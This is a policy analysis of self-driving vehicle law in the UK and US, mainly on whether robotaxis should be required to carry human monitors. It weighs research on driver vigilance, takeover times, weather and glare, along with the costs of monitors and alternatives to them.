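### Which parts of the Act are in force

Most of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from 28 July, lists what had taken effect and what was still to come.

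| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Permits for passenger services (Part 5) | In force since 15 May 2026, apart from civil penalties and a few procedural details |
| Ban on calling unauthorised cars "self-driving" | Applies from 7 January 2027 |
| Safety principles for the self-driving test | Government consultation open until 9 September 2026 |
| Authorisation of vehicles and licensing of operators | Waiting for further regulations |

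The government can't authorise any self-driving vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. The draft principles aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The ban on misleading terms covers marketing to British users, and the protected words include "autonomous" and "driverless". It appears to prevent Tesla from using the name Full Self-Driving to advertise a car that needs constant supervision.

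The passenger permits allow pilots to begin before full authorisation exists. While a company provides a service under a permit, the law doesn't treat its car as a taxi, minicab or bus, so the licensing rules that assume a driver don't apply. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

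### London's robotaxis still have drivers

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but they didn't use the new permits. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed their cars as minicabs. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. The driver is responsible even if the software misreads a red light and the car crosses the line.

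No operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September. Waymo had hoped to open a full service there that month, but it still had no permit in November, and Auto Express doesn't expect the service to start before 2027.

A permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants TfL to consider factors including congestion, wheelchair access and passenger safety, and would like the government to hand over to TfL the power to grant permits.

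TfL has six weeks from the government's request to consent or to refuse with written reasons. If it does neither, the Act treats it as having consented. If TfL refuses because of wheelchair access, proof that the vehicle's network identifies every traffic light correctly would not answer that objection.

The possibilities for a company in late 2026 differ widely between these places:

| Place | Testing | Paid rides |
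|---|---|---|
| New York City | With a specialist at the wheel and a city permit | No driverless rides |
| Massachusetts | Automated tests need a state application | No driverless rides until the law changes |
| Minneapolis | Waymo tests with drivers | State law doesn't allow driverless rides, according to Tabke |
| California | With or without a driver, under the matching permit | Driverless rides with permits, but none by Waymo on freeways |
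| London | With a driver, or without one under a permit | With a minicab driver now; without one only under a permit |

### Congress has not yet overridden the states

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicle design, while states regulate drivers and traffic. A federal vehicle standard overrides conflicting state standards on the same matter. But no federal standard covers a vehicle's ability to drive itself, so states can still require a human driver.

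The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would change this for cars and trucks by setting federal safety standards for automated vehicles and overriding many state restrictions. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told FreightWaves that it would slice the current patchwork of state rules "to tatters", including laws that prohibit driverless vehicles. The bill advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, though the small number of votes suggests that this was a subcommittee vote.

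A separate bill on trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, has much broader support. The House transport committee approved it on 22 May by 62 votes to 2. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a committee vote, despite its title. It adds that the energy committee had approved other vehicle legislation without major provisions on automated driving.

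Neither bill was law in June. Minneapolis was still voting on its own requirement in October, and Massachusetts had no law allowing driverless services at the end of November. There is therefore no sign that a federal override had taken effect by the end of November.

Even if the truck bill passed, nothing would change on the road until the transport department wrote a safety standard, which it would have two years to do, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Manufacturers would then have to submit a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as ones driven by people. For Level 4 and 5 trucks, the manufacturer would take over the duties a human driver has while driving. The bill would also let companies use cab-mounted beacons in place of roadside warning signs, ending the indirect ban on driverless trucks.

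Even this bill would still require a person on board trucks carrying dangerous goods that need warning placards, and on vehicles that mainly carry children, such as school buses. A Level 3 truck would need someone in the driver's seat who could take over.

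## Should a human driver be required when perception is good?

Suppose a car's network reads lights and signs correctly nearly all the time. The safety argument for requiring a human driver anyway has four steps:

1. Recognition sometimes fails, even in a good system.
2. A person in the car would notice the failure.
3. That person would act in time.
4. The crashes avoided are worth what the person costs.

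Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance made a version of this argument when they warned, according to FOX 9, that a driverless car has no human to step in during an emergency. After the nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility, hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second and third are harder to defend because the person in the seat would be watching a computer drive, which is a different task from driving.

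### Would a person notice?

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful, so the decline wasn't simply due to relaxing too much.

Researchers from Rice University and Texas Tech later tested 60 people on a drive of the same length. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent during the drive, according to Electronics360, and most missed cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions or strayed into their lane. Lead author Eric Greenlee says in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers must stay alert until the systems are completely reliable, but that they clearly aren't.

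On real roads, people also do other things while partial automation is on. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two month-long studies by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group, of only nine drivers, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time.

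In the second study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or one every three miles. About half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Over the month, first warnings became 26 per cent more frequent and escalated warnings became 64 per cent less frequent, as the drivers learned how long they could look away before they had to nudge the wheel.

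Tesla's own figures suggest that drivers are more attentive. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for European approval, covers 513 million lane changes that Full Self-Driving made in North America. Only 2.5 per cent of them came within seven seconds after the car had warned the driver about inattention. The sample is huge, but the percentage depends on how well the car detects inattention. Digital Trends points out that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring won't activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, and drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low.

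Even a driver who is looking at a hazard may not respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 people in highly reliable automated cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers, who worked for Volvo, attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. They say the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act.

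A paid monitor would probably do better than a private owner, because a company can train its monitors, limit their shifts and film them. But the job gets harder as the car's driving improves. If a car needs a human to intervene once in 10,000 hours, a monitor who works 2,000 hours a year will have to intervene once every five years on average.

### Would the person act in time?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or the appearance of a hazard, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

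| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert, compared with no alert | 0.58 s faster |
| Audible alert, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 s faster |

A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and another 32 while braking at 3 m/s², for a total of 70 metres. Drivers holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds, which raises the total to 82 metres. In the earlier example of fog with 100-metre visibility, the network could first read a light at 77 metres. If a driver holding a device can see no farther than the network, the car stops 5 metres past the line.

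Nearly all these experiments used simulators, and takeover time doesn't measure how well people drive afterwards. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes.

If the network classifies a red light as green with high confidence, there is no alert. The monitor may see the red light but expect the car to brake, as it has hundreds of times before. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² has to start braking 32 metres before the line to stop at it. If the monitor brakes one second after that point, the car needs to brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time. After one and a half seconds it needs 8.5 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. After two seconds it can't stop before the line. A monitor could avoid this by always braking early, but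 would then be doing much of the driving.

### People in fog, rain and bright sun

In *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested 76 drivers in a simulator. Each read aloud from a tablet while the car drove itself, then got a warning 20 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Every driver did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog.

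| Weather | Visibility | Hands, feet and eyes ready | Signals to change lane | Collisions and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 2.52 s | 8.8 s | 2 in clear weather and rain together |
| Snow | 200 m | About 2.5 s | 16.3 s | 23 |
| Fog | 100 m | 2.65 s | 18.8 s | 50 |

The drivers were ready to take control almost as quickly in fog as in clear air, but they couldn't avoid an obstacle they couldn't yet see. The test was harsh in one respect: the automated car kept its speed in fog, up to 60 mph, while a well-designed system would slow down before handing over control.

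*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) seems to contradict this. Across 540 simulated takeovers by 30 drivers, reducing visibility to 140 metres had no significant effect on takeover time. But the drivers were following a car 44 to 89 metres ahead, which was close enough to be seen through the fog. Both experiments suggest that fog has little effect on drivers' reactions unless it hides what they have to react to.

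The best large study of sunlight and crashes, Redelmeier and Raza's *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (2017), used hospital records of 11,539 patients admitted to a Toronto trauma centre over 20 years. It compared the weather at each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week before and one week after. Bright sun raised the risk of a life-threatening crash by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 24). Rain and snow raised it too. The effect of sun wasn't limited to dawn and dusk, so glare can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and Raza suspect that bright light makes drivers underestimate their speed.

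A human monitor therefore tends to be least reliable when the cameras are. But a person can lower the visor or move their head, and may then see a traffic signal that the camera can't. None of these experiments tested whether people can do this when the sun is low behind the signal.

### What a monitor might be worth

The fourth step depends on how safe the car already is. At 20 hours a day and an average of 15 mph, a robotaxi covers about 110,000 miles a year. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxi has 82 per cent fewer, the reduction Waymo reports. It would then have about 0.08 injury crashes a year. If a monitor prevents half of them at the cost given earlier, $146,000 a year, each crash avoided costs about $3.7 million.

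If the car is only as safe as an average human driver, the cost falls to about $670,000, so a monitor is much better value in an unproven car than in one with a long, good record. The assumption that a monitor prevents half of the crashes is generous, because other road users cause many of them.

### The case against the requirement

Opponents of requiring a driver argue that the system drives at least as safely as people and that a person at the controls adds nothing, so the rule only delays a benefit. Mayor Frey told FOX 9 that requiring a driver in a driverless car makes no sense (*Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). Waymo says its supporters include Minnesota chapters of Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind (CBS News, *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*).

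Waymo's crash record supports the first premise for ordinary conditions. IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", Mass Transit reports. Drivers' unions counter that the cars can't cope with severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic (Rogelberg 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

An average can't settle that dispute. Suppose again that people have four injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxi has 0.72. If the robotaxi has 0.4 in ordinary conditions, which make up 99 per cent of its driving, its rate in the remaining 1 per cent would be

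$$\frac{0.72 - 0.99 \times 0.4}{0.01} \approx 32$$

That is eight times the average human rate. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are this bad in any weather, but their overall record could not rule it out.

Good perception doesn't guarantee good driving. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* lists cars that passed stopped school buses and one that drove through a police stop. These look more like failures to understand a scene than failures to see it. A human driver might have prevented them, since a school bus with flashing lights is an obvious cue.

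The second premise, that supervision adds nothing, is too strong. Only a minority of the drivers on Volvo's test track crashed while looking at the object, so supervision probably prevents some crashes, even if it's unreliable. The claim that supervision adds little to a car that is already very safe would be easier to defend.

The third premise depends on companies staying away. If Waymo ran its cars with monitors, Minneapolis would still get most of the safety benefit. But the cost of a monitor makes Waymo unlikely to do this, so Waymo and Frey are probably right on this point.

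### Two cars with the same crash rate

Suppose two driverless cars each cause ten crashes per million hours. One crashes only in glare, which makes up 1 per cent of its driving, and the other crashes at random. Suppose also that a monitor prevents 70 per cent of crashes in good visibility but only 40 per cent in glare, because the sun dazzles the monitor too.

| Policy | Monitor hours | Prevented in the glare car | Prevented in the random car |
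|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at all times | 1,000,000 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Monitor only in glare | 10,000 | 4 of 10 | Almost none |
| No driving in glare | 0 | 10 of 10 | Almost none |

A permanent human monitor is a poor remedy for the glare car, because keeping the car off the road in glare prevents more than twice as many crashes as a monitor would and reduces service by 1 per cent. No such restriction helps the random car, so a monitor may be the best protection until the software improves. A regulator therefore needs to know when a car fails as well as how often, because treating both cars alike would be wrong for one of them.

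### Reasons that don't depend on perception

Supporters also want someone to be accountable. Council member Wonsley argued that without the ordinance, residents would face the effects of robotaxis with no way to hold anyone accountable, Jalopnik reports. A human driver gives the police someone to ticket. But a monitor may be blamed for an error that left less than two seconds to respond, while the company that wrote the software pays nothing. California and Britain have chosen to hold the company responsible, which seems fairer, provided the penalties are large enough to matter.

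Abdullahi Abshair, a ride-hailing driver and union organiser, says he has helped drunk passengers get home safely and older passengers carry groceries. Frey's veto letter cites passengers whose drivers cancelled because of a wheelchair or service animal, and others who fear assault by a driver. A person in the car helps some passengers but deters others, and a city could require help for those who ask for it without putting a person in every car.

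The need to clear the way for emergency vehicles is a better argument for having someone on board. A person can move a stopped car out of a fire engine's way within seconds, without having to pay unbroken attention for 40 minutes. Much of the evidence against human monitors concerns sudden danger and doesn't apply to a car that is already standing still. Staff stationed around the city could do the same for many cars but would take longer to arrive.

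For many supporters, jobs matter most. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* quotes council vice president Jamal Osman urging Mayor Frey not to "veto immigrant jobs". Frey compares ride-hailing drivers to elevator operators, whose work disappeared. Neither that comparison nor better vehicle perception would help a driver who loses an income next year.

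Jobs monitoring robotaxis would replace only some of the driving jobs at risk. A car that runs 20 hours a day needs three or four full-time monitors, so 500 cars would employ about 1,750 people, while Minneapolis has some 10,000 ride-hailing drivers. If the rule keeps robotaxis out, it protects more existing jobs but acts as a ban, as its opponents say. Income support or a levy on robotaxi trips would address the job losses more directly.

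Finally, residents may want a say in what drives on their streets. In a Pew poll that Rogelberg cites, 71 per cent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer replies that residents want to be able to choose, according to FOX 9. That addresses the concern for passengers, but not for pedestrians, who can't choose which cars they meet at a crossing. St. Paul's council president, Rebecca Noecker, wants to hear from residents before deciding on rules and hasn't ruled out monitors. Her approach respects local consent without assuming that residents need a monitor.

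### Alternatives to a permanent requirement

A city could require a driver only in bad weather. This would suit snow, which forecasters can often predict a day ahead, giving companies time to call in staff. It would work badly for glare that lasts a few minutes or fog that arrives during a trip. The driver should also drive from the start of the trip, since the drivers in Li and colleagues' study had the most trouble taking over in fog. If a company can't staff its cars, it can keep them parked.

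Remote assistance costs much less than a driver in each car, and it suits cars that have stopped and need advice. It can't help when a car wrongly detects a green light, because the car would be in the junction before anyone looked at the video. It can also fail when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. If fog stops 500 cars together and 50 remote workers spend two minutes on each, the last cars wait 18 minutes for help. An operator would therefore have to show that it has enough staff for the largest number of cars likely to need help at once.

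Staged permits, like California's, require a driver during early testing but not in later stages. A regulator could extend them by weather as well as by area, for example by allowing driverless trips on dry days first and in snow after a winter of supervised driving.

The requirement could also end automatically once a company meets a published standard. At a Minneapolis hearing, resident Shawn Stephenson suggested that robotaxis should be at least as safe as current services. The thought experiment suggests applying that standard separately to each condition that matters, such as low sun, fog and snow, with an independent body checking the data. China's new compulsory standard already includes third-party confirmatory tests, according to Digital Trends.

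A large operator could meet such a threshold for injury crashes. If Waymo had three or fewer injury crashes in 2.2 million miles of low sun, 1 per cent of its total mileage, it could show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below the human average assumed above. A city would have to accept evidence from elsewhere, which is reasonable for low sun, because it looks much the same in Phoenix as in Minneapolis, but not for snow. A company with little winter experience would therefore have to keep human drivers in its cars, or keep the cars off the road, until it had collected evidence from snow.
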